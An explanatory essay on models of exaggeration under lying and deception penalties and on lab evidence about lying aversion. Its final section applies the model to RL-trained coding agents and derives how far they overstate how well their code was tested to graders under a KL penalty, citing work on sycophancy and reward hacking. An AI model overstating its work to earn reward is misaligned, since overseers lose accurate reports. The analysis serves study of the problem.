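Let λ be 0.8, Δ be 2 and e be 1. When c is 1, the equation becomes β² + 1.2β − 1 = 0, so the sensitivity β and the average exaggeration are both about 0.57. When c is 0.1, the equation becomes β² − 0.6β − 0.1 = 0, so β rises to about 0.74 and the average exaggeration to about 7.4.

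In the next table, the variance of true quality is 1. The investor's remaining uncertainty is the variance left after he hears the rating. It cannot fall below 0.20, because that is the analyst's own remaining uncertainty.

| Lying cost (c) | Sensitivity (β) | Average exaggeration | Language noise passed on | Investor's remaining uncertainty | Analyst's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 97% | 0.49 | 0.16 |
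| 1 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 76% | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 7.4 | 16% | 0.21 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.79 | 79 | 2% | 0.20 | 31 |

A harsher penalty on literal untruth shrinks the exaggeration but makes the ratings less informative. Suppose the rulebook overrates a company by one unit. When the lying penalty, c, is 10, the analyst stays close to the prescribed rating and passes on 97 per cent of the error to the investor. When c is 0.1, the penalty is weak enough for her to depart from the rulebook, and the deception cost gives her a reason to do so. She leaves out 84 per cent of the error and adds 7.4 to every rating, and the investor subtracts that 7.4.

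Without a deception cost, she would have no reason to correct the rulebook. She would add the same amount to every prescribed rating, and the investor would recover s + x exactly. His remaining uncertainty would be 0.5 at any c above zero, so a heavier lying penalty would reduce only the exaggeration.

### Penalizing deception instead

Raising the deception cost has the opposite effects. With c at 1, increasing e from 1 to 10 cuts the investor's remaining uncertainty from 0.38 to 0.21, because the analyst now corrects most of the rulebook's errors. The average exaggeration rises from 0.57 to 0.74. Exaggeration that the investor expects is not misleading, so it adds nothing to the expected deception cost. The investor also reacts more strongly to a more informative rating, which gives the analyst more reason to inflate it.

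The information in the ratings depends only on the ratio of e to c. Multiplying e by ten therefore informs the investor exactly as well as dividing c by ten, but the analyst loses much less. Her loss is 0.59 when c is 1 and e is 10, and 2.7 when c is 0.1 and e is 1. The average exaggeration is ten times as large in the second case.

This comparison explains Bertomeu and Cheynel's advice on penalties. A regulator who wants the investor to learn nearly everything the analyst knows could reduce the lying cost towards zero, but the analyst's loss would then grow without limit. Combining a very heavy deception cost with a moderate lying cost achieves the same aim with a smaller loss. As the deception cost e grows, the lying cost c that is best for the analyst approaches λ divided by the standard deviation of the language noise, which is about 0.92 here, and her loss approaches 0.69. Half of that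 loss comes from exaggerating and would rise if c were lower. The other half comes from departing from the rulebook to correct its errors and would rise if c were higher.

The regulator could also abolish the lying penalty and rely only on a very high deception cost. The analyst would then communicate through cheap talk, naming ever narrower intervals, and her loss would approach 0.79. The lying penalty lowers her loss slightly in this example, but would raise it if the rulebook were noisier.

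Bertomeu and Cheynel then add a penalty on claims that are both untrue and misleading. It is proportional to the lie multiplied by the investor's error, so it is positive when the analyst overstates and the investor overestimates. When the lie and the error have opposite signs, the penalty becomes a discount. Suppose the rating prescribed by the rulebook is too low for a company. If the analyst rates the company above that level and the investor still slightly underestimates it, her lie has made him better informed, and the discount largely cancels the other two penalties.

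With c at 1 and e at 100, her loss is 0.68. The strongest combined penalty that never gives her a net subsidy cuts her loss to 0.004 and raises the investor's remaining uncertainty only from 0.200 to 0.206. As e and the combined penalty grow further together, the investor learns everything she knows and her loss falls to zero.

A deception penalty needs an enforcer who eventually learns something about the truth. Bertomeu and Cheynel consider a court that sees the rating and the rulebook but never learns how good the company was, so it cannot distinguish a strategic misstatement from an honest correction of the rulebook. In every linear equilibrium, the deception penalty then adds no information, and the investor's remaining uncertainty returns to 0.5. Literal falsehood is much easier to check, which may be why many laws target it even though penalizing it can make reports less informative.

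Under American securities law, the regulator can penalize a material misstatement without showing that any investor relied on it, but damages at trial usually depend on losses that the misstatement caused.

### When investors don't know the motive

The second failure can occur even when the language has no flaw. *Reporting Bias*, a set of lecture slides by Nguyen (2015), works through the article of the same name by Fischer and Verrecchia (2000). A manager privately observes a firm's earnings and reports them with some exaggeration. Her payoff is yP − (c/2) × (exaggeration)², where P is the share price and y, her motive, is how much she gains when the price rises by one unit. Only she knows y, which may be negative, for instance if she wants to buy shares cheaply.

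If the share price rises by β for each unit of reported earnings, a manager exaggerates by βy/c, where y is the strength of her motive to raise the price and c is the severity of the penalty for exaggerating. Investors know the average motive, so they can subtract the average exaggeration, but a high report could still come from either a good firm or a manager with an unusually strong motive.

Suppose earnings reveal the firm's value exactly and the variance of that value is 1. Then β satisfies:

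β + (σ/c)²β³ = 1

where σ is the standard deviation of the motive. With an average motive of 1 and σ at 0.5, the results are:

| Lying cost (c) | Price response (β) | Average exaggeration | Spread of exaggeration (standard deviation) | Investors' remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 0.93 |

Here a weaker penalty makes the reports less informative because it magnifies the differences between managers, as it did with the earlier analysts whose biases differed. If every manager had a motive of 1, then with c at 0.1 they would all exaggerate by 10 and investors would learn the exact truth. Uncertainty about motives makes the share price respond less to reports, so managers gain less by exaggerating and the average exaggeration falls to 3. A smaller average exaggeration therefore does not prove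 that reports have become more reliable.

Managers only lose from being able to exaggerate in the basic model, but in Fischer and Verrecchia's model they benefit on average if the standard deviation of the motive exceeds its mean. Investors then subtract little from a manager's report, because she is almost as likely to want the price to fall as to rise. When the average motive is 1, an individual manager benefits if her own motive is above 2 or below zero, far from what investors expect.

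How much this matters depends on how well real investors know managers' incentives. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues examine how this uncertainty varies across industries and with firms' size and growth.

Bertomeu and Cheynel's extension to unknown motives combines the two failures. Take their earlier example, with e at 1, and give the analyst a private motive with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The investor's remaining uncertainty is about 0.39 when c is close to zero. It falls to 0.34 when c is about 0.2, because the penalty restrains the analysts with the strongest motives. Beyond that point it rises towards 0.5 as analysts stick to the flawed rulebook. The earlier result that a weak lying penalty brings the investor close to full information therefore depends on his knowing the analyst's motive. With a very heavy deception cost, near-full information is possible again, and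 the best lying cost is still moderate.

### Higher stakes and muddled information

Frankel and Kartik (2019) study the same problem more generally in *Muddled Information*. Each person in their model has a natural action, which is what she would do if nobody were judging her, and a gaming ability, which determines how easily she can improve on it. A student's natural action might be her test score without special preparation, and her gaming ability might depend on whether her parents can pay for a tutor.

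A student knows both her ability and how much she gains from tutoring, but colleges see only her test score. A high score could come from a strong student or from a well-tutored one. If everyone gained equally from tutoring, colleges could subtract the gain, but scores hide information about ability because some students gain more than others. In Spence's model, workers differed only in ability, so employers could infer it from schooling.

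Frankel and Kartik find that higher stakes reveal less about natural actions and more about gaming ability. In the simplest version, a person's observed result is:

n + mβg

where n is her natural action, g is her gaming ability, β is how strongly the observer reacts to the result, and m measures the stakes. Fischer and Verrecchia's managers fit this formula, with the motive as g and 1/c as m. Suppose n and g are unrelated and both have a variance of 1. When m is 0.25, results explain about 95 per cent of the variation in natural actions. This falls to 68 per cent when m is 1 and 34 per cent when m is 4. The share of the variation in gaming ability that they explain rises from 5 to 32 to 66 per cent.

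Stakes also rise when more people look at the same result. If employers began to check credit scores, borrowers would have more reason to polish their scores, and banks might learn less from them. Frankel and Kartik call this an externality because the new observers make the information worse for those who already used it.

Evidence from Brazil, however, suggests that test scores can be more informative when the stakes are higher. *Stakes and Signals* compares similar students who took the same standardized test, either as a low-stakes check on their schools or as an entrance exam for the country's top universities. The gap between rich and poor students widened when the stakes were high, as the theory would predict if wealthier students prepared more. But the high-stakes scores better predicted how students did at college.

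This doesn't contradict the mathematics, which predicts only that scores will reveal less about natural ability. College results may also depend on whatever makes students good at preparing for tests, such as money or discipline, and the theory predicts that high-stakes scores reveal more about that. The study does show that higher stakes don't necessarily make a measure worse for its actual purpose.

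### Committing to react less

The observer may be able to limit the damage by reacting less to the data. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, consider a decision-maker who wants to match each person's treatment to that person's natural action. For example, a search engine wants to rank websites by their real relevance, but website owners differ in how much they tailor their pages to the ranking formula.

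In the example where both variances and m are 1, a naive search engine studies websites before anyone tries to manipulate its rankings, finds that the data match relevance perfectly, and sets β at 1. Owners then start gaming the formula. The search engine collects new data, finds a weaker relationship and lowers β, which reduces the gaming, and so on. The process can settle at a β of about 0.68, which matches the relationship in the data it produces. This is also the equilibrium when the two sides choose their strategies simultaneously.

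Frankel and Kartik prove that the search engine would do better to commit to a lower weight, in this case about 0.59, which reduces its average squared error from about 0.32 to 0.29. Part of this error comes from manipulation, which makes the data less informative, and the rest comes from using the data badly. At a weight of 0.68, the second part is at its minimum of zero, so lowering β by 0.01 adds only about 0.0004 to it, while the fall in manipulation takes about 0.006 off the first part.

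The commitment is hard to keep. Once owners have adapted to a weight of 0.59, the data would justify a weight of 0.74, and using it would cut the error to about 0.26. If owners expected this change, they would manipulate more and the gain would disappear. Competition makes the commitment even harder to keep, because a bank that deliberately underused credit scores would lose out to other banks. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect a competitive market to settle at the equilibrium weight. A government rule, or collusion between the banks, might make lending decisions more accurate.

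Commitment helps modestly in this example, but it can help a great deal when people with low natural actions tend to be the best at gaming. In the extreme case, the equilibrium rule can be almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the best committed rule is almost perfect.

When the data have several parts, an intermediary can provide some of the commitment that the decision-maker lacks. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) studies an intermediary who combines several features of a person into one score for the decision-maker. The most useful score gives some features too little weight, to discourage people from distorting them, and others too much, so that it is still right on average. The decision-maker prefers this score to seeing all the features, because if he saw them he would be tempted to rely too heavily on the ones people can manipulate.

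The advice to react less also depends on what the decision-maker values. An employer may want staff who are good at preparing for tests. In the example, if gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what he wants to measure, he should react more strongly than in equilibrium. He should also consider reacting more strongly if the effort itself is useful to him, as when a test makes students study things worth knowing. If he cares about the time and money people waste on manipulation, he has another reason to react less.

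### Which results depend on linear rules and normal distributions

The formulas for β assume that the investor's estimate rises in a straight line with the report. This is consistent with rational belief when distributions are normal and penalties are squared. With other distributions, the line would usually bend, and an analyst might exaggerate more in some parts of the scale than in others. Even without normal distributions or squared penalties, an observer generally cannot work out two unknown quantities from one number.

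Bertomeu and Cheynel show that their equilibrium is unique within a broader class that allows curved responses and ranges of claims, if both penalties are above zero, higher ratings always raise the investor's estimate, and a few technical conditions hold. They leave open whether equilibria outside this class could be more efficient. Their model also has a linear equilibrium in which higher ratings lower the investor's estimate. When c is 0.1 and e is 1, the investor learns almost nothing in this equilibrium, but the analyst might prefer it because she loses only 0.56 instead of 2.7.

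The result for very small lying costs deserves the most caution. In the table, the analyst adds 79 standard deviations of true quality to every rating, and the investor would have to know the size of that addition almost exactly. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally. If c is exactly zero, the rating conveys no information in the only linear equilibrium.

The finding that higher stakes reveal less about natural actions rests on weaker assumptions than the advice to react less. Frankel and Kartik prove versions of the finding for general payoffs and costs, and use the linear model as an illustration. They prove the advice only for linear rules. Frankel and Kartik (2020) acknowledge in slides that non-linear rules can typically do better, and that it is less clear what "reacting less" would mean for a non-linear rule. They obtain a similar result in a simple model where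 information is lost because results have a maximum, so the advice does not depend entirely on differences in gaming ability.

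## Lying costs and exaggeration measured in people

Michaely and Womack (1999) found that stock analysts' recommendations were too optimistic and attributed this to conflicts of interest. Kartik and colleagues list three such conflicts from the finance literature. An analyst may want to win investment-banking business for her firm, raise the commissions its brokers earn, or please a company's managers so that they keep giving her information. Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that investors respond differently to the same recommendation, and argued that some investors are more sophisticated than others.

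These findings fit a model with lying costs, but they also fit one without them in which some clients are credulous. Researchers also can't observe an analyst's private opinion of a company, so they can't measure how far her report departs from it. In a laboratory, an experimenter can control what the sender knows and remove any fine for lying. If people still hold back from profitable lies, the reason must be their own preferences or how they think about the game.

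### Senders who reveal too much

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. A sender learned which of five values was true and sent a message to a receiver, who then chose an action. Both sides earned on average almost exactly what the theory's most informative equilibrium predicts. But senders revealed more of the truth than that equilibrium predicts, and receivers relied more on their messages, a pattern economists call overcommunication.

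*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* describes the pattern in 25 years of cheap talk experiments. As the theory predicts, senders convey less information when their interests differ more from the receiver's. But they add some amount to the true value instead of just reporting which interval contains it, and receivers can infer more from these claims than they could in equilibrium.

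This resembles the equilibrium with a lying cost, in which every analyst adds b/k. The paper calls such exaggeration strategically unstable, meaning that players could do better by changing their behaviour. That holds only if they care solely about money. If lying bothers them, adding a fixed amount could be stable.

A dislike of lying doesn't always improve communication. In an experiment by Cabrales and coauthors, the sender's and receiver's interests sometimes conflicted and sometimes agreed, and miscommunication was more common than in earlier studies. Some participants seemed to have a lying cost, but senders may have lied anyway to stop the receiver from earning more than they did.

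### Does the size of the gain matter?

Gneezy (2005) used a simpler game, in which a sender knows which of two states is true and makes a true or false claim about it to a receiver, who then chooses an action. He varied how much a lie would earn the sender and cost the receiver. Senders considered the harm to the receiver when deciding whether to lie. They were also less willing to obtain a favourable outcome by lying than to choose the same outcome directly, which suggests they disliked the lie itself.

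Hurkens and Kartik (2008), in *Would I lie to you?*, showed that Gneezy's data could be explained by a simple hypothesis, that some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the outcome of the lie to the outcome of the truth. Suppose half of all people never lie. If a lie gains the sender little and hurts the receiver badly, perhaps only 40 per cent of the others prefer its outcome, so 20 per cent of people lie. If it gains the sender a lot, perhaps 90 per cent of the others prefer its outcome, so 45 per cent of people lie, although nobody has become more tolerant of lies.

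Hurkens and Kartik then ran similar experiments. They confirmed that people were averse to lying, and again could not reject the hypothesis of two types. That doesn't prove the hypothesis, but the result fits poorly with Kartik's own model, in which every sender has the same moderate k. Under the two-type hypothesis, some people would have an infinite k and the others a k of zero.

Other experiments also found differences between people. In *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017), some participants reported the truth without first checking how much it would pay them. Others checked, and lied only if the truth paid badly. The first group resembles the people Hurkens and Kartik describe as never lying. But Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) report in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* that Gibson, Tanner and Wagner (2013) found a wide range of attitudes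 to truthfulness rather than two types.

### Honesty or limited thinking?

Senders might also overcommunicate because they don't think many steps ahead. Suppose lying is free and the sender's bias is 0.2. The simplest sender tells the truth. A sender who thinks one step further expects the receiver to believe her, so she adds 0.2. A receiver who anticipates this subtracts 0.2, and a sender who anticipates that adds 0.4. If most people stop after a step or two, claims are moderately inflated but still informative, even though lying is free. These theories are called level-k models, where k is the number of reasoning steps, not the cost intensity.

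*Cheap Talk Games* offers some support for this explanation. The same Taiwanese subjects played a game with five possible states and a simplified version with three. They overcommunicated, but their behaviour was closer to equilibrium in the three-state game. Having fewer states makes the game easier to think through, but there is no obvious reason it would make people mind lying less.

Lafky and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other with 240 students in Hong Kong. In their main game, a computer chose blue or green with equal probability and showed the colour to the sender. The sender could say "blue", "green" or "either", and the receiver then chose X, Y or Z. The table gives the points each player earned.

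| Receiver's choice | Sender's points if blue | Receiver's points if blue | Sender's points if green | Receiver's points if green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 80 | 30 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Z | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If messages revealed the colour, the receiver would choose X for blue and Y for green. A sender who saw green would then get 10 by admitting it and 30 by claiming blue, so she would lie. If both players care only about their own points, the only equilibrium outcome is therefore that the receiver learns nothing and chooses Z, which gives him 50. In the experiment, receivers averaged 57.6.

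To find out why, Lafky and colleagues put 160 of the students in teams of two. Before choosing a message, each sender told her teammate how she expected the receivers to respond, which message she favoured and why. The computer then picked one of the two at random and sent the message she had chosen, so each had a reason to give the other good advice.

If the receiver had acted as the senders expected, 85 per cent of their messages would have earned them as many points as possible. But only 7 per cent of their stated expectations matched the equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the message. Three research assistants classified the written explanations and found a concern for payoffs in 95 per cent and a wish to be truthful for its own sake in only 6 per cent.

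Senders also knew whether a round would count towards the receivers' pay. They sent true messages 81 per cent of the time when it did and 79 per cent when it didn't, so concern for the receiver seems to have had little effect. Lafky and colleagues acknowledge that this concern might have mattered more with larger payoffs.

The explanations suggest that strategic thinking was the main cause of overcommunication in this game, but honesty was often profitable too. When the colour was blue, both sides wanted X, and 93 per cent of messages said "blue". A sender who saw green and expected to be taken literally would earn 50 by saying "either", which was vague but true, 30 by lying and saying "blue", and 10 by saying "green". A lying cost isn't needed to explain most of the honesty in this game, but a student who disliked lying would often have sent the same messages.

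A second game gives more reason to suspect a dislike of lying. The sender announced which of two actions she would take, and then she and the receiver chose their actions at the same time. She earned more if the actions matched, and the receiver earned more if they didn't. In 44 per cent of cases, the sender did not choose the most profitable pair of announcement and action, given what she expected the receiver to do. In about three quarters of those cases, she had announced her action truthfully.

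Finally, the students rolled two computerised dice and reported the lower number, earning more for a higher report. Lafky and colleagues found that senders who were honest about the dice told the truth in 89 per cent of their colour-game messages, compared with 75 per cent for those who lied about the dice.

However, the relationship was not statistically significant when Lafky and colleagues analysed individual senders. Senders who told the truth in both rounds of the colour game were 25 percentage points more likely to report the dice honestly than those who lied in both, but the standard error was 14 points. A sample of 78 senders is too small to establish or rule out a strong link. Lafky and colleagues reasonably warn against assuming that people who are honest about dice will also be honest in games with a listener.

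### Vague claims instead of lies

People who dislike lying may still mislead by saying less. Lafky and colleagues cite two experiments, by Sánchez-Pagés and Vorsatz (2009) and by Khalmetski, Rockenbach and Werner (2017), in which senders could avoid an outright lie by staying silent or being evasive.

In the colour game, 53 per cent of messages about green were "either", and only 4 per cent were "green". Nearly all the vague messages were the most profitable choice given the sender's expectations, so most of them can't be attributed to conscience. But senders who were honest about the dice said "either" 29 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for those who lied about them. The honest senders were not significantly more likely to name the true colour.

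Lafky and colleagues therefore distinguish an aversion to lying from a wish to inform people as accurately as possible. Their results suggest that the aversion carries over between settings somewhat better than the wish does. This fits Kartik's assumption that a vague but true claim carries no penalty, so it is up to the listener to be sceptical.

### When nobody can check

Strategic thinking matters much less when there is no receiver to outwit. Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) introduced a task in which each person privately rolls a die and earns more money for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the experimenter knows how often each number should come up across the group.

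*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2016) combines 90 studies that used such tasks, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. About half were students, and the others included children, bankers and nuns. Because some studies used coins or draws from an urn instead of dice, the paper puts all reports on a common scale, from −1 for the report that pays least to 1 for the report that pays most. A score of 0 means the report pays as much as honest reporting would on average.

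If people cared only about money, the average would be 1, but it was 0.234, so they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In a typical experiment with a maximum payment of $1, people would take home an average of 62 cents, compared with 50 cents if everyone were honest. Reports were no higher in studies where people repeated the task, and were similar when the money came from another participant instead of the experimenter. Other research has found that behaviour in these tasks correlates with cheating outside the laboratory.

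This is strong evidence that many people bear some cost when they lie, even without a fine. The effect of higher stakes is harder to reconcile with the squared penalty. The maximum gain from lying ranged from a few cents to $50, but an extra dollar changed the average report by no more than 0.005. Under a squared penalty, multiplying a salesman's commission by ten should make his lie ten times larger, until he reaches the top of the scale. Either the cost of lying grows with the stakes, or many people would not lie for any amount in this range while others would lie for very little.

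### Small lies and the wish to look honest

In almost every experiment with a six-sided die, people reported fives as well as sixes more often than one time in six. Some people with low rolls must have claimed a five when they could have claimed a six, which economists call a partial lie. Liars of Hurkens and Kartik's second type would all have claimed a six, whatever they had rolled.

Most lies are maximal rather than partial. Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018), in *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, found that liars claimed the highest outcome more often than any other. In Lafky and colleagues' dice task, where the computer recorded the rolls, 28 per cent of reports were true, 58 per cent were maximal lies and 14 per cent were partial lies. About one lie in five was therefore partial.

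A person might tell a partial lie because a bigger lie troubles her more, as Kartik's model assumes, or because claiming a five looks more honest than claiming a six. Gneezy and colleagues found evidence for the second reason. Partial lies were more common when the experimenter couldn't see the true outcome, and also when the highest outcome was less likely. Neither change affects the distance between the claim and the truth. But a liar can pass as honest only if the experimenter doesn't know the truth, and claiming the top outcome looks more suspicious when it is rare.

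Abeler and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in new experiments with 1,610 students in Nottingham and Oxford. In one, each student privately drew a chip marked 4 or 10, reported a number, and received that many pounds. A tenth of the chips were 10s for one group of students, and six tenths were for a second group. The experimenters chose the group sizes so that about 131 people in each should have drawn a 4. In the first group 80 people reported a 4, but in the second only 43 did. If nobody with a 10 reported a 4, then 39 per cent of those who drew a 4 lied in the first group and 67 per cent in the second.

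The lie and its gain were the same size in both groups, so a cost that depends only on the truth and the claim can't explain the difference. Wanting to look honest can explain it, because a claim of 10 arouses less suspicion when most chips are 10s.

Another experiment tested whether people lie more when they think others do. Abeler and colleagues led some students to expect that 41 per cent of earlier participants had reported a 10, and others to expect 62 per cent. In the first group 55 per cent reported a 10, compared with 49 per cent in the second. The difference was not significant, although the experiment could have missed a small effect.

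They also varied whether the experimenter could discover the truth. Students drew a number from 1 to 10, some of them on a computer that recorded it. These students were then supposed to take that many pound coins from an envelope on their desk and leave. The experimenter could later compare the coins taken with the number drawn, but didn't know who had sat at the desk. Students over-reported much less in this version than when they drew chips privately, and none took less than they were entitled to.

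Of the many explanations that Abeler and colleagues considered, only two survived all their tests. Both combine a dislike of lying with a wish to be seen as honest. They illustrated one of them with a formula for a person who reports r on a die and receives r units of money:

payoff = r − 3 (if the report is false) − θΛ(r)

Here Λ(r) is the share of liars among everyone who reports r, and θ measures how much the person cares about looking honest. It varies evenly across people from 0 to 12. In equilibrium, 37 per cent of reported sixes and 15 per cent of reported fives are lies, and nobody falsely claims a lower number. The payoffs for three people who each rolled a one are:

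| Concern for looking honest (θ) | Reports 1 | Reports 5 | Reports 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.70 | 2.26 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.10 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.70 |

The first person claims a six, the second claims a five, and the third tells the truth. The direct cost of lying is the same for every lie, whatever its size, but some people lie only partially, claiming a five, because fewer of the people who report a five are liars than of those who report a six. The formula predicts that 7 per cent of the whole population report a one, 20 per cent a five and 27 per cent a six, which is close to the average in the 90 studies.

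Partial lies are therefore weak evidence that the cost of lying rises smoothly with the size of the lie, but they don't rule it out. When the experimenter can discover the truth, the formula predicts that every liar will claim the maximum, because all lies look equally bad. In the experiment with the coins, about 40 per cent of liars took less than the maximum. They may have felt worse about bigger lies, or they may have cared how much the experimenter thought they had cheated, as in a model by Dufwenberg and Dufwenberg (2018). Both explanations that survived the tests allow for a direct cost that grows with the lie.

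Dice are also a poor test of the prediction that everyone exaggerates, which depends on very small lies carrying almost no penalty. The smallest lie about a die adds 1 to the roll. Under a squared penalty, that lie gains one unit of money and carries a penalty of k, so anyone with a k above 1 reports honestly. The same person would exaggerate slightly if she could add a hundredth to her roll. The many honest reports in these experiments could come from people with a squared penalty and a high k, as well as from people who refuse to lie at all. To tell these two groups apart, an experiment would have to let people exaggerate by very small amounts.

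## What plays the part of the lying cost when an agent is trained

The developers of an AI agent choose many of the penalties that shape its reports, whereas nobody can set how much a person dislikes lying. A coding agent, for example, writes software, tests it and tells the user how well it was tested. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a reward model (an AI system trained to imitate people's judgements) or another language model acting as a judge.

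If the grader reads the agent's final report but doesn't rerun the tests, a report that makes the work look thoroughly tested earns more reward, whether or not it is accurate. Kartik's model applies to this situation.

| In the model | For the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | The agent and its grader |
| Type (t) | How strongly the test results support the view that the code works, from 0 to 100 |
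| Claim (m) | How strongly the report states that the code works |
| Bias | The extra reward for a more favourable belief in the grader |
| Lying cost | The expected penalty for a misstatement |

If the agent has tested the main features but not the error handling, t might be 60. "I tested the main features" is then roughly true, while "everything is tested and working" is a claim near 100. Suppose each extra point in the grader's estimate earns the agent a reward of g = 0.01. Like the salesman on commission, the agent then always earns more from a higher estimate.

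### The penalty for drifting from a reference model

Training usually starts from a language model that can already write sensible reports, called the reference model. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the agent's behaviour drifts from the reference model's. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of different outputs have changed. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, averaged over the outputs that the agent now produces. The algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 optimises this combination of reward and penalty, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

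The KL penalty works as a lying cost if the reference model is honest, because an agent that starts to exaggerate also drifts from the reference. The penalty itself doesn't depend on whether the agent's claims are true.

With β as the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximise:

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference)

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof of the solution, which many fields had found before. The best possible agent produces each output with a probability proportional to:

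(reference probability) × e^(reward/β)

Now suppose the reference model's claims follow a normal distribution with mean t and variance σ². They are honest on average but vary a little in tone. The probability of a claim m is then proportional to e raised to the power −(m − t)²/(2σ²). If the grader takes claims literally, the reward is gm, and training adds gm/β to the exponent:

−(m − t)²/(2σ²) + gm/β

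Completing the square turns this into:

−(m − t − gσ²/β)²/(2σ²) + terms that do not contain m

This is another normal distribution with the same variance, but its mean is t + gσ²/β. Training therefore raises the average claim by gσ²/β.

If σ is 5 points and β is 0.04, the agent exaggerates by 6.25 points on average, so it claims about 66 when its evidence supports 60. A β of 0.04 is a common choice when a program can check the answers, according to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which also tries a β of 1 as a stress test. With a β of 1, the exaggeration would be only 0.25 points.

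The penalty is also quadratic, like the lying cost. The KL divergence between two normal distributions with the same variance σ² is proportional to the square of the distance between their means, which *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (2026) uses to simplify a different training problem. If the means are x apart, the penalty is βx²/(2σ²). This is Kartik's lying cost with k = β/(2σ²), so the exaggeration of gσ²/β equals g/(2k), the same as the salesman's.

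Exaggeration incurs a smaller penalty when the reference model's tone is more variable. If σ rises from 5 to 10, the average exaggeration rises from 6.25 to 25 points, because the reference already makes inflated claims fairly often and training only has to make them more frequent. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general version of this result to explain why training on human preferences can make models agree with users' mistakes. When the pressure from the reward is weak, the change in any behaviour is approximately its covariance with the reward under the reference model, divided by the penalty weight. Here that covariance is gσ², so the formula holds approximately even if claims aren't normally distributed. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia also show that training hardly changes a behaviour when the reference almost always acts the same way.

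### When the anchor is weak or dishonest

If the reference model overstates by 8 points, the trained agent overstates by 14.25, and the penalty now discourages it from becoming more honest. Kartik's general model allows for this, because it doesn't require the true claim to be the one with the lowest lying cost.

An honest reference can also lose its influence if developers replace it with the latest version of the agent after each round of training, as some do. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that if every round runs to completion, the best policy after i rounds is the same as under a single penalty with weight β/i. In the example, each round adds another 6.25 points, so after four rounds the agent exaggerates by 25. Still, in that paper's experiments, replacing the reference worked better than weakening the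 penalty.

Other developers have dropped the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites recent large training runs that succeeded without it, and adds that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not fix the reward. Without the penalty, the only lying cost left is what the grader deducts for misstatements.

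The derivation also assumes that rewards stay in proportion to claims. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not solve the problem when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few outputs get scores that are far off. Suppose the reference model writes a strange report once in a million times, and the grader wrongly gives it 5 more than a normal report. Raising its frequency to one in a hundred adds 0.05 to the average reward but only about 0.003 to the KL penalty when β is 0.04. The agent could gain a lot of reward from such reports while barely changing its usual claims.

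### Predictions for trained agents

Suppose the developers deduct c times the square of the exaggeration from the reward, on top of the KL penalty. The same calculation then gives an average exaggeration of gσ²/(β + 2cσ²). Inflation should fall smoothly as c rises, without reaching zero.

| Graded penalty (c) | Average exaggeration, β = 0.04 | Average exaggeration, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | No limit |
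| 0.0008 | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| 0.0024 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.008 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If an experiment found that agents suddenly became completely honest at some value of c, it would count against this prediction.

A grader that developers freeze during training should keep overestimating the agent's work, by 6.25 points in the first example. If they retrain it on cases where they know the truth, it should learn to subtract the exaggeration. This may drive claims higher, as economists' models suggest, depending on the reward. When every point earns the same reward, a fixed discount doesn't change what the agent gains from one more point, so its claims stay the same.

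Retraining the grader can make claims climb if the reward levels off as the grader's estimate rises. Suppose the agent's reward is highest when the estimate is 10 points above the truth, and falls by 0.0008 times the squared distance in points from that target. With σ at 5 and β at 0.04, the KL penalty has the same weight as the reward, as if k were 1 in the analyst's case. With a frozen grader, the agent exaggerates by 5 points. If developers keep retraining the grader to subtract the latest average exaggeration, the agent's claims rise towards 10 points above the truth. Retraining the grader on the opinions of people who believed the reports would not have this effect, because those opinions wouldn't train it to discount the agent's claims.

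Ratings with a maximum should bunch at the top. Suppose the agent must rate its testing from 1 to 5, and each step up earns 0.1. An honest reference gives the correct rating 80 per cent of the time and is one step too high or too low 10 per cent of the time each. When the correct rating is 1 or 5, it can miss in only one direction, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. With β at 0.04, the trained agent gives a 5 about 60 per cent of the time when the correct rating is 4. If each rating is correct equally often, the share of 5s rises from 20 to 32 per cent.

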